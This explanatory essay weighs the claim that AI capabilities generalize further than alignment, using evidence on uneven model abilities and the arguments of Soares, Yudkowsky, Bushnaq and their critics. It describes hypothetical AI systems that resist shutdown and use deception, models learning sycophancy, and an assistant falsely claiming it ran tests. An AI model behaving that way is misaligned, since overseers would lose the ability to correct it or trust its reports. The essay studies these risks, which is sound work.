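# Uneven capability generalization in AI models and the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

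## What the claim says and what uneven capability means

The asymmetry thesis is the claim that an AI system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. Capability means what a system can do when it tries, such as predict, plan, prove a theorem or write code. A system is aligned if it is disposed to act as its developers or users intend. The thesis has been part of the case for worrying about advanced AI since 2022, and people have disputed it for about as long. One group of objections starts from the fact that current models' capabilities are uneven.

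Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, is a good example. In July 2026 it helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials between spaces with the same number of dimensions. It said that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere at once, again with polynomials. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Levent Alpöge with refuting it in three dimensions on July 19. The Taiwanese news site TechNews, in *數學界天翻地覆，代數幾何 87 年懸案「雅可比猜想」遭 Claude 證偽* (2026), identified Alpöge as an Anthropic employee and the model as Claude Fable 5. The counterexample takes three lines to write down. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), explains that the map can be undone near every point but still sends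 three different points to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). This is quick to check, but blind search was not a practical way to find the map. Tao counts 1,329 coefficients that all have to vanish, against 120 free choices in a general polynomial of the same degree.

That same month Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 85 pictures with a question about each. One task was to count the separate regions in a picture, such as the patches of grassland in what looks like an aerial photograph. The model got none of five right, while three people got all five. Over all 17 tasks the model solved 3.5%, while the people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute a picture. Spending 31 times as much on the model's reasoning did not help. Letting it write and run its own image-processing code raised its score to as much as 50.6%, at around 14 minutes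 a picture. Zhang and colleagues were looking for a weakness, and they designed the pictures so that a short description in words would not be enough to answer the questions. Still, it would have been hard to predict so large a weakness from the algebra.

Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning far more uneven than a person's. Models' abilities are also jagged within mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discussed this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He found the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models beat all people at every aspect of mathematics, because models work so fast that they would then have produced many more results. He had no precise way to describe which problems suit them. Saying that they are good at counterexamples is not enough, since they also find difficult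 proofs. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly.

The word "general" is awkward for a system like this. Its abilities extend beyond its training examples, since nobody had a counterexample to train it on. But it also fails where a person would not expect trouble.

### How models come by their abilities

A large language model starts out as a network of adjustable numbers whose output is noise. In pretraining, developers have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right tokens a little more likely. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers the way its developers want. Reinforcement learning works without examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores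 the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models more capable and better behaved. So if capability and alignment do generalize differently, the explanation can't simply be that they come from different training methods.

The training distribution is the range of situations and texts that training covers. A task is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in some way that matters to the task. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks enables a model to succeed at a task it was not trained on.

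A toy model shows why it is hard to see in advance which differences matter. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements, so memorizing a million of them would help little. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move short of solved and on a board already in order, where it only had to stop. It made these mistakes with high confidence, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

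This happened because Bhatia drew the training boards at random, and a random board has about one chance in three million of lying within 20 moves of the solution. A million boards may well include none. A nearly solved board is the easiest kind for a person, but for this model it was about as far from the training data as a board could be. Because difficulty for people differs from distance from training, a model can fail at something easy without being weak at the harder things around it. It is unclear how much of this carries over to a model like Claude Fable 5, since Bhatia's model was trained only on sliding tiles.

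### The thesis and why it matters

The thesis is that as an AI system moves into situations unlike its training, it remains capable even after it stops being disposed to do what its developers intended. The best-known statement comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares adds the condition that capabilities must first have begun to generalize far. He uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when capabilities leap ahead and alignment fails to follow.

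An AI that keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but stops pursuing what its developers wanted is more dangerous than one that loses both its skills and its good behaviour. The second can still do damage, but it lacks the skill to outwit people.

Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, whose engineers train AI systems in games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for restraint. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and the engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, but its training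 to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to avoid shutdown, using deception when that is useful. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, while nothing comparably strong pulls a system toward the goals its makers had in mind.

If this is right, good results on today's systems are weak evidence about how later, stronger ones will behave, and the failure would come when the system can do the most damage. A developer could see a system pass every test and still discover the problem too late to act on it.

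### What "generalizes further" could mean

People have understood these two words in at least three ways.

The most literal way to read the claim is as a comparison between a trained skill, such as long division, and a trained disposition, such as honesty with users. The comparison is about how far from the training data each one keeps working. OpenMind's systems fit this description, since they accepted shutdown until they changed.

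Other people use the claim to describe what ordinary training produces by default. In their view, a system trained on varied, demanding tasks with human feedback becomes broadly competent, because there are few ways to do well on such tasks without real competence. But it does not acquire the intended goals, because many other goals would have earned the same scores. The system may never have been aligned, and may instead have had something else that looked like alignment throughout training.

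Some people compare judging an outcome with achieving it. It is easier, for example, to recognize that a patient has recovered than to cure the patient. If a system can learn from text which outcomes people like, but needs far more than that to bring them about, then in that sense alignment generalizes further than capabilities, which is the opposite of the claim.

Two people could disagree about whether capabilities or alignment generalizes further and both be right about the same model, because they mean different things. One says that capabilities generalize further, meaning that training will produce a model that is brilliant at chemistry but has goals nobody chose. The other says that alignment generalizes further, meaning that a model can already tell that a world with a cure for Alzheimer's disease is better than one without, although it cannot find the cure. The two may still disagree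 about whether a model that can tell good outcomes from bad ones will work toward the good ones, which neither claim covers.

The three meanings also call for different evidence. Comparing how far traits generalize means measuring a skill and a disposition inside and outside the training distribution and seeing which drops more. Good behaviour during training is almost no evidence of what goals training produces by default, because the right goal and wrong goals that resemble it all produce that behaviour. Comparing judging with doing means checking a model's judgments against its own performance. In one maze from the picture test, a Claude agent's code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a path straight through it. The agent looked at the drawing and accepted it, though Zhang and colleagues remark that a glance would have exposed the mistake. The case shows that a model can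 fail at judging as well as doing, although checking a route through a maze is very different from judging what people value.

### Knowing what people value

Understanding what people want is a capability, like knowing chemistry, whereas alignment is acting on what they want. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to defraud the victim.

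This affects how one reads test results. A model that gives excellent answers to moral dilemmas has shown that it can work out what people would approve of. Soares says in advance that such results are not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is, and expects them to create a false sense of security. One could reply that a system has to know what people value before it can act on it, and that this knowledge might make the disposition to act on it easier to instil, but that would take an argument beyond the test scores.

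A model can also fail at a task without being misaligned, as when Claude Fable 5 miscounts patches of grassland because it can't do the task. Some cases are harder to classify. In tasks where models had to say which parts of two panels differed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings and never reported a false one. It nearly always answered "none", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as falling back on the safe answer. The scores don't show whether the model failed to register that it was missing anything, which would be only a failure of capability, or whether something in it registered that it couldn't tell and it answered "none" anyway, which would be a small failure of honesty.

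### Kinds of capability failure

The debate about uneven capabilities draws on three kinds of failure. A model misses an inference from trained facts when it cannot use what plainly follows from a statement it has learned. In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned "A is B" fails to recall that B is A. A model's reasoning is brittle when it solves a problem but fails on a version with different wording, numbers or size. Its skill profile is uneven when it performs far better than most people in one field and far worse in another.

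Missed inferences, brittle reasoning and uneven capability profiles are different phenomena, although writers often list them together. A missed inference can happen well inside the training distribution, when the training text contains a fact but the model can't retrieve it in the reverse direction. Brittle reasoning is a failure to transfer a skill to slightly different problems. An uneven profile doesn't require any failure of transfer, since a model could perform consistently within every field and still be excellent at algebra and very poor at visual tasks. Unevenness also depends on the standard of comparison, since counting regions is "easy" only because people find it easy.

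The same set of results can show brittleness, inconsistency and unevenness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When credit required being right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is brittleness, and some is inconsistency that would appear even if the question stayed the same. The results also show unevenness, since 73% of the wrong answers across the models were in visual perception. The figures are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

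Uneven capability raises two questions for the asymmetry thesis. Are capabilities general enough for the thesis to apply to existing systems, and is alignment any less general? Most of the argument over jagged models has been about capabilities, but the thesis compares capabilities with alignment. Suppose a model's reasoning collapses when someone alters a problem. In the literal sense of "generalizes further", this counts against the thesis only if the model's good behaviour holds up at least as well under a similar change. If its honesty fails under a smaller change, then its capabilities did generalize further, even though neither generalized very far.

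## The case that capabilities generalize further than alignment

The case for the thesis starts with how training corrects an AI system's errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. A system with a false belief about its surroundings will make some false predictions. In training, those errors raise the loss, a number that measures how badly the system is doing, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to lower it. Training also corrects a faulty method of forming beliefs, since it leads to errors in one subject after another. Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back". There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, and even a crude training process will push a system toward it.

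Unlike a wrong belief, a wrong goal need not cause failed predictions. Suppose a cleaning robot is trained in rooms where the only way to get dirt out of its camera's view is to remove the dirt. A robot whose goal is a clean room and one whose goal is a clean picture will behave identically there and earn identical scores. In a house with rugs, the second robot may sweep dirt under them. Its beliefs about rugs, dirt and cameras can all be accurate, so no failed prediction will ever push it toward the goal of a clean room. It also has no reason of its own to change its goal, because it would judge any new goal by how clean the picture ends up. Yudkowsky holds that many different goals are stable in this way.

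Trainers can penalize behaviour they object to, but Yudkowsky gives several reasons why this isn't enough. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what they approve of also learns their mistakes. A capable enough system can also get good scores by deceiving them. And trainers can't let a system act in the most dangerous cases and then penalize it, because they might not survive its first mistake. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones. The 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the aim as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, because otherwise people have no grounds for confidence about situations they can't check.

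Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", and Soares attaches the same condition to the claim. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for alignment. He would accept an AI that could carry out a decisive feat of superhuman engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Competence as a basin

The argument from feedback doesn't explain why a system should become competent at things it never trained on. Yudkowsky's explanation is that complicated thinking machines work because of a fairly simple core structure, which is useful wherever the world is orderly. On his account, this is why people can walk on the Moon although none of their ancestors had to. He also gives the example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever can drive a red car can also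 drive a blue one.

Soares calls this core an "attractor well", meaning that training tends to arrive at it from many starting points. For instance, a system that learns a strategy game and a system that learns to debug programs both do better if they notice their own mistakes and plan several steps ahead. He compares this to arithmetic, where sharing out bags of apples and adding up bills rely on the same rules because one simple structure underlies both.

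A system's competence doesn't determine its goals, which Soares calls a free parameter. A route planner can have excellent maps and a fast search method whatever destination the user enters, and better maps don't change the destination. Soares thinks there is a basin of attraction for capabilities, but no second one that pulls an AI's goals toward those people want. For the same reason, he isn't reassured by models that answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But if someone enhanced both animals until they understood genetics, Soares sees no particular reason why the chimpanzee would be more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

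Some trained behaviour becomes harder to maintain as a system grows more capable. A system that is switched off can achieve hardly anything, so almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to avoid shutdown. MIRI's list compares training a system to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic but adding, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the problems the system practised, but it is likely to fail on new ones because everything else the system has learned about addition contradicts it.

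One reader of Soares's post asked why a system that learns to think accurately should also learn, at about the same time, to pursue goals coherently. The reader compared this to mass and energy, which are equivalent. Before the Industrial Revolution, it would still have been a mistake to infer that people who were about to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter, because making even a little matter takes a huge amount of energy. Similarly, doing science and avoiding shutdown may share an underlying logic, but an AI might still become a superb scientist long before it resists being shut down. The basin argument doesn't establish how long that interval would be. Its length matters because people might use the interval to get help with alignment from systems that still accept correction.

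*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, tries to describe what would happen inside the network. Early in reinforcement learning, the network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. Training favours whatever performs better, which may be a single coherent planner. But the planner would store its goal in a different form, and nothing in the score requires that goal to match the one the rules of thumb served. The system would then become more capable without keeping its earlier alignment. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well, so this is best read as a sketch of how the failure could happen.

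### What training scores reward

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of models, published a version of the case in August 2026 that relies less on the basin metaphor. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post Bushnaq wrote while at the company Goodfire AI, starts from the ordinary fact that a training environment is never quite what its designers think it is. Labels contain errors, programs have bugs, and the model can find strategies that nobody considered.

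Mistakes in training do fairly little harm to capabilities. If developers want a model to memorize weather data and load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still know more than it did at the start. Even a model that cheats on maths problems by fooling a good marking program has to be fairly clever. General ability lowers almost any loss, so almost any training increases it, including training that has gone somewhat wrong.

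The intended values lower the loss only if the scoring rewards exactly those values, and it rarely does. If graders read a hundred answers and prefer flattery to sincerity in five of them, a model that is always sincere will satisfy them 95 times. A model that flatters in those five cases and is otherwise sincere will satisfy them every time, so training will favour it. Bushnaq gives the example of a model with something like human empathy, which might spend part of its effort during ten million calculus problems wondering whether this was the best thing to be doing. A model with a stranger goal that left it completely absorbed in calculus would score slightly better. On this view, the problem arises before a model meets any unfamiliar situation, because the scoring penalizes some of what a well-meaning model would do.

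Bushnaq reports no experiments, and the argument about capabilities has a gap. Even if general ability would lower the loss, training may not find it, because a large stock of narrow tricks might also lower the loss. The sliding-tile model from Bhatia's experiment solved nearly every random board but failed on a board one move from finished, so what it had learned was narrower than an understanding of the puzzle.

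### Repairing skills and repairing values

Bushnaq's other argument concerns a deployed model that trainers no longer correct. Suppose nearly all the logarithm problems in its training data happened to have answers starting with the digit 2. The model learned a proper method for computing logarithms, but it also learned a bias toward answers starting with 2. When it needs the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.91, it writes 2.91.

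The mistake probably won't last. Raising e to the power 2.91 gives about 18 instead of 50, so the answer is inconsistent with other things the model can work out. If the model uses the wrong number in a simulation of a suspension bridge, the bridge will behave absurdly in a storm. To make the simulation work, the model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it without relying on its earlier guess about the 2. Nobody had to plan this correction, and the trainers may never have known about the coincidence in the data.

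For values, Bushnaq imagines training data meant to teach niceness, with graders who sometimes reward sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The model comes to value doing things that seem nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. As with the logarithms, it has learned a mixture of something its developers wanted and something they didn't. It may notice its desire for dependent users, but it can only judge whether that desire is a fault by its own current desires. No physical failure, such as a bridge collapsing in a storm, would show that it had chosen wrongly. It might get rid of the sycophancy, get rid of the niceness instead, or merge the two into a new trait that nobody would have predicted from either.

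Bushnaq grants that a model could also have a desire to hold whatever values its developers intended, which would give it a reason to correct itself. But the developers would still have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to outweigh the model's other desires, which is much the same problem they began with.

The logarithm example describes a steady pressure toward the right answer, while the sycophancy example has no steady pressure in any direction. A model whose values are mostly good could therefore use them to remove a bad one, and the argument shows only that developers can't rely on this. The argument is also limited when applied to skills, because Bushnaq says models repair only flaws that leave them thinking clearly enough to see that something is wrong. People can check whether existing models meet that condition.

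### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares both draw on human evolution. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in people's ancestors, which is roughly how well a creature spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. But people don't aim at it. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they can't understand genetic fitness. People can understand it, but they still eat and have sex mostly for the same reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, they became able to travel to the Moon, which is far from anything selection had directly favoured.

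MIRI's list emphasizes how late human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and that the divergence still hadn't happened by then. Contraception and much other technology came in a short burst near the end. An observer checking after 40,000 years would have found little to worry about.

Bushnaq uses the same history to contrast repairing skills with repairing values. A rush of adrenaline helps a person facing a tiger but hurts one taking a maths test. People know this and try to stay calm during the test because they want to do well. They also know that sex with contraception does not help pass on their genes, but few see their desire for it as a fault to correct.

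Chess players and nuclear physicists appeared even though nobody was trying to produce them. The fact that nobody was trying to align people with genetic fitness therefore doesn't explain why people didn't end up aligned with it.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human leap in capabilities had causes peculiar to evolution and culture. In most species, whatever an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. At a conservative two adjustments a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a generation of twenty years, while natural selection takes a single step. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, much less of it was lost. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have moved about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

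Pope therefore argues that people became good at many things by gathering knowledge about them over generations, and he sees no need to suppose that brains suddenly became much more general. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They use most of their computing power to train a single large model, rather than putting a model through a billion steps of learning, deleting it and making one small change to the design of the next. Pope thinks AI could still advance very fast, for instance by taking over AI research, but he expects existing alignment methods to carry over fairly well if it does.

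Pope has separate objections about goals. According to a summary of his *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, evolution could shape human learning only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system directly. Pope also denies that modern people are ancestral people moved to a new environment, because modern people grew up with ice cream and contraceptives and their brains learned from that experience. In machine learning terms, ancestral and modern people come from different training runs. If so, the differences between them are a poor guide to how one trained system will behave when its environment changes.

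Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he replies to Pope that culture also depended on people's ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer named Ev, who wants to make creatures with high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that can learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. They do well when she tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and she then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games instead of their neighbourhoods, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Hardly anyone offers their life savings to become a sperm donor, even though this could increase their genetic fitness.

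Here Ev stands for the programmers, and what a person learns over a lifetime stands for an AI's training. The surprises come mostly from the creatures inventing things that didn't exist when Ev tested her design. The story best fits an AI that keeps learning after release and can change the world it acts in.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, in Byrnes's summary of their replies, question whether Ev should be disappointed, since people still have children, the species hasn't gone extinct and it may one day spread through space. Byrnes responds that the story doesn't specify exactly what Ev wanted, but that she would certainly be surprised. He also accepts that real developers have tools Ev didn't use. They can test a system more thoroughly before releasing it, examine its inner workings and supervise it while it runs. He considers supervision the biggest difference.

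One real case remains in which strong selection for a result produced capable minds that don't aim at that result. It shows that this can happen, but not how likely the same failure is when the designers know about it in advance and can intervene along the way.

### Which premises depend on capabilities

Evidence that models are jagged bears on only part of this case. These are the premises about capabilities, which such evidence could weaken:

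- The world corrects false beliefs and bad methods, so a system with enough training comes to reason well in general. Lasting blind spots would count against this.
- A fairly simple core underlies competence in many fields, and training tends to find it. A model that was only a bundle of separate skills would be a counterexample.
- General ability is what lowers the loss across many kinds of training. This is in doubt wherever narrow tricks do the same job.
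- A capable agent notices and repairs its own faulty skills. The agent that drew a path through a hedge, looked at the drawing and accepted it failed to do so.

These are the premises about goals, and no failure at counting or algebra touches them:

- Nothing outside the trainers corrects a goal that merely fits the training cases.
- Imperfect scoring favours some goals over the intended one.
- An agent that examines its own goals has only those goals to judge them by.
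- No basin pulls a system's goals toward what people want.

Critics have to challenge the premises about goals on other grounds. The researcher Beren Millidge does this by arguing that human values are easier to learn than the skills for acting on them. The premises about goals give reasons to expect that alignment will fail to carry over, so someone who rejected every premise about capabilities could still expect AI systems to end up with the wrong goals. But the thesis that capabilities generalize further than alignment is a comparison, so it also depends on the premises about capabilities.

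The premise that competence leads a system to resist shutdown is partly about what the system will try to do and partly about what it can do. It applies only to a system that can work out what it would lose by being shut down and plan accordingly. A model that planned well in some fields and badly in others might resist shutdown in some situations and comply in the rest.

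## The case that uneven capabilities undermine the claim

A model that can refute an old conjecture but can't count patches of grassland doesn't look much like a system that has found the general skill of thinking that Soares expects training to teach. One can turn this suspicion into an argument against the thesis:

1. The thesis rests on a pull. Training draws a system toward one general skill of thinking, and nothing comparable draws it toward the goals its developers intend.
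2. If training exerted that pull, a system that succeeded at hard tasks would also succeed at easy tasks close to them.
3. Often it does not.
4. So a system's capabilities, like its alignment, stay close to what its developers trained.
5. So capabilities and alignment do not differ in kind, and the thesis is wrong.

Few people explicitly use this argument against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The idea of a pull toward general capabilities is Soares's own. The middle steps come from people who doubt that models generalize well, but they are usually arguing about something else, such as how soon AI will be able to do most jobs, and hardly any of them go on to conclude that the claim is weaker.

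People who do criticize Soares and Yudkowsky by name tend to use other arguments. Pope disputes the analogy with evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also reject that analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and they complain that Soares and Yudkowsky offer parables about fictional AIs instead of evidence from real ones. They don't argue from uneven capability. This is a little surprising, because they published the piece through their company, Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI models, and other sceptics cite the demand for such tasks as a sign that models generalize badly.

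### Why sceptics think models generalize badly

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He described asking a model to fix a bug and the model introducing a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

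Part of his explanation is that companies have to choose what to practise in reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining they used all the text they could get. He suspects that they choose tasks resembling the tests on which they will later publish scores. This would do little harm if practising for a test also taught a model the wider subject. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

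Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but has been looking at cars for years with eyes and a brain that evolved to see. However, people also learn to write code and do algebra from very few examples, though their ancestors did neither. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and not just more inherited knowledge. This isn't decisive, since algebra might draw on abilities that evolved for other purposes. But if he is right, models lack something close to the general skill that Soares expects training to find.

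The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closest to saying what we should expect if a skill is general. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she writes that a person's skill at one thing can often predict their skill at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI. She attributes this to how models learn. People are curious and learn by acting on the world, while a language model starts by predicting text that people wrote. She thinks models' mistakes show that their internal picture of the world, if they have one, is unlike ours.

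Mitchell also warns that a good score may not reflect the skill it seems to. A 2018 paper described a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Such a network has learned little that would help with a related medical task. Its failure there wouldn't show that real skill fails to transfer, so examples like this are weaker evidence against the thesis than they first appear. Misleading scores also can't explain every success, since the counterexample Claude Fable 5 found to the Jacobian conjecture is correct regardless of how the model found it.

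*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can handle the full range of problems people can.) One of Sotala's tests was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid, where the task was to get from one arrangement to another in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer was presented as double-checked, but pieces vanished and reappeared partway through. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as a carefully optimized minimum, but the true minimum is 15. The six pieces must travel at least 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares, for a total of 15, and a solution exists that needs no extra moves.

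When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to solve such a puzzle in general, it described a suitable algorithm. Given the same pieces in the next message, it wrote the code, ran it and found the 15-move answer. Claude could describe and apply a method that worked, but hadn't used it unprompted. This poses a difficulty for Soares's argument, because stopping to ask what method a problem calls for is the sort of lesson he expects many different kinds of training to teach.

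Sotala's explanation borrows from Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk. On this view, a model finds the most similar problem it already knows, fills in some details and solves that, while a person can build a new picture of the problem. Sotala asked Claude for ideas for a story about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors. The agents could have used their own authority, but disguises are common in stories about investigators.

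### Skill from practice

If models learn this way, they should be good at whatever resembles their training and unreliable elsewhere. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) argues that this has happened. Reed sees no sign that models are accumulating a single general intelligence. In his view, they get good at what they practise, and their uneven abilities mostly reflect which data their developers had. He points to how the practice tasks are made. By Mechanize's own description, a single engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure that someone noticed in a leading model. *Large language models are general but not that general*, by DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng, also calls the process piecemeal, but stresses that language models are more general than earlier kinds of AI.

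Patel draws a similar conclusion from what AI companies spend money on. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he asks why they would drill models in using a web browser or Excel if the models would soon be able to learn on the job. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a separate training process for every small part of their jobs, or a new one for the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently.

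The spending is only indirect evidence. A company might train a skill once and copy it to every user because that is cheap, even if each copy could have learned the skill on its own. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which no one can train into a model in advance.

Reed also expects the pattern to last because, for most tasks, the internet holds plenty of writing about the task and almost no record of anyone doing it. Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion, but Reed doesn't think it plays well. He compares training on this kind of writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed is arguing against the idea that AI systems doing AI research in a sealed data centre would soon become superhuman at everything,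 and he doesn't discuss alignment.

One reader of Reed's post objected that generalization needn't improve smoothly as training data grows. In grokking, a network that has only memorized its training examples can, after much more training, abruptly start getting new examples right. A long record of piecemeal progress would then be a poor guide to future progress, although the reader admitted that nobody knows where the jump would come for large models.

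### How much the failures count against a general skill

The argument assumes that a system with a general thinking skill would succeed at easy tasks similar to the hard ones it can do. People don't always do this. A reader of Sotala's post pointed to psychology experiments in which students who have learned to solve a puzzle behave as if they had learned nothing when given the same puzzle with different names and pictures. Another reader blamed bad teaching in schools and thought human brains were capable of better.

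People are Soares's main example of minds that became general. He adds that a mind doesn't have to fall far into the well to do impressive things, and that people are not very orderly thinkers in an absolute sense. The pull he describes would therefore increase transfer, but it wouldn't guarantee success at every neighbouring task. "Easy" is also a human standard, and the nearly solved boards that Bhatia's network failed to solve were easy only for people. A failure at an easy task shows that the pull, if there is one, has not yet taken a model as far as it has taken people.

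The failures also keep changing. Readers soon reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could solve Sotala's puzzle, o3 by writing a search program. Sotala had said in advance that this would prove nothing, because a company can train a model on any published task. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can use the same puzzles to test whether Sotala was wrong. Discussion with readers also lowered Sotala's confidence that models trained to reason at length would leave the overall picture unchanged, from about 70% to at most 30%.

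*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that people have repeatedly declared something impossible for language models, only for the next version to do it. The Jacobian counterexample is clearly a new result, and it counts against Sotala's forecast that models would keep improving at tests while producing few new results. Yet the model that found it also failed almost all of the picture test. Any list of particular failures goes out of date within months, but similar ones keep turning up, so success at hard tasks still often doesn't carry over to other tasks.

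### A comparison between two traits of one system

If the sceptics are right that models generalize badly, one could conclude that the claim is false or, more weakly, that today's models provide no evidence for it.

The strong conclusion doesn't follow, because the sceptics and Soares are making different comparisons. Sutskever claims that models' skills generalize less far beyond their training than people's skills do beyond what they have practised. The thesis is that a model's skills generalize further than its own good behaviour does. These claims can both be true. More evidence that models fail at easy tasks lowers the estimate of how far their skills generalize, but it doesn't show how far their good behaviour does.

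A coding assistant might learn to program in Python and to report honestly on its work, yet solve only half as many problems in an obscure programming language that a human programmer would pick up in a week. Those coding scores don't show whether its honesty generalized as far as its skill. The assistant might start claiming in the obscure language that it has run tests when it hasn't, so that its honesty fails while it can still solve half as many problems as in Python. Or it might report every failure truthfully in any language, in which case its honesty has generalized further than its skill.

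Even if capabilities and alignment both stay close to training, as the argument says, capabilities could still generalize further. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that good behaviour carries over at least as far as skill does in the same models. The sceptics offer almost no evidence for this claim about alignment. One of the puzzling failures Mitchell lists even points the other way. Developers train models extensively to refuse dangerous requests, but users still get the forbidden information by wording the request cleverly.

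Supporting the missing premise with theory instead of measurements would require showing that only a pull toward general thinking could make skills carry further than good behaviour, and that training will never produce that pull. Both claims are doubtful. Yudkowsky's point that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals applies to each skill separately, so it doesn't require a general skill. Reed's account may even imply a worse outlook for alignment. If systems get good at whatever gives them practice and a reliable signal of success, their skills will improve as companies deploy them, because customers notice broken code. There is much less of a signal about how a system would behave if it could get away with doing harm. Reed doesn't draw this conclusion, but it is a natural one from his premises.

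Most of the sceptics don't believe that models will always generalize badly, either. Sutskever takes people as proof that a better way of learning exists, and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly. Patel expects human-like learners within a decade or two. Sotala thinks AGI will take at least a few more breakthroughs, and Reed says superintelligence is possible. Mitchell quotes a harsher view from Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. But their view concerns only one kind of training, and the thesis is about AI systems in general.

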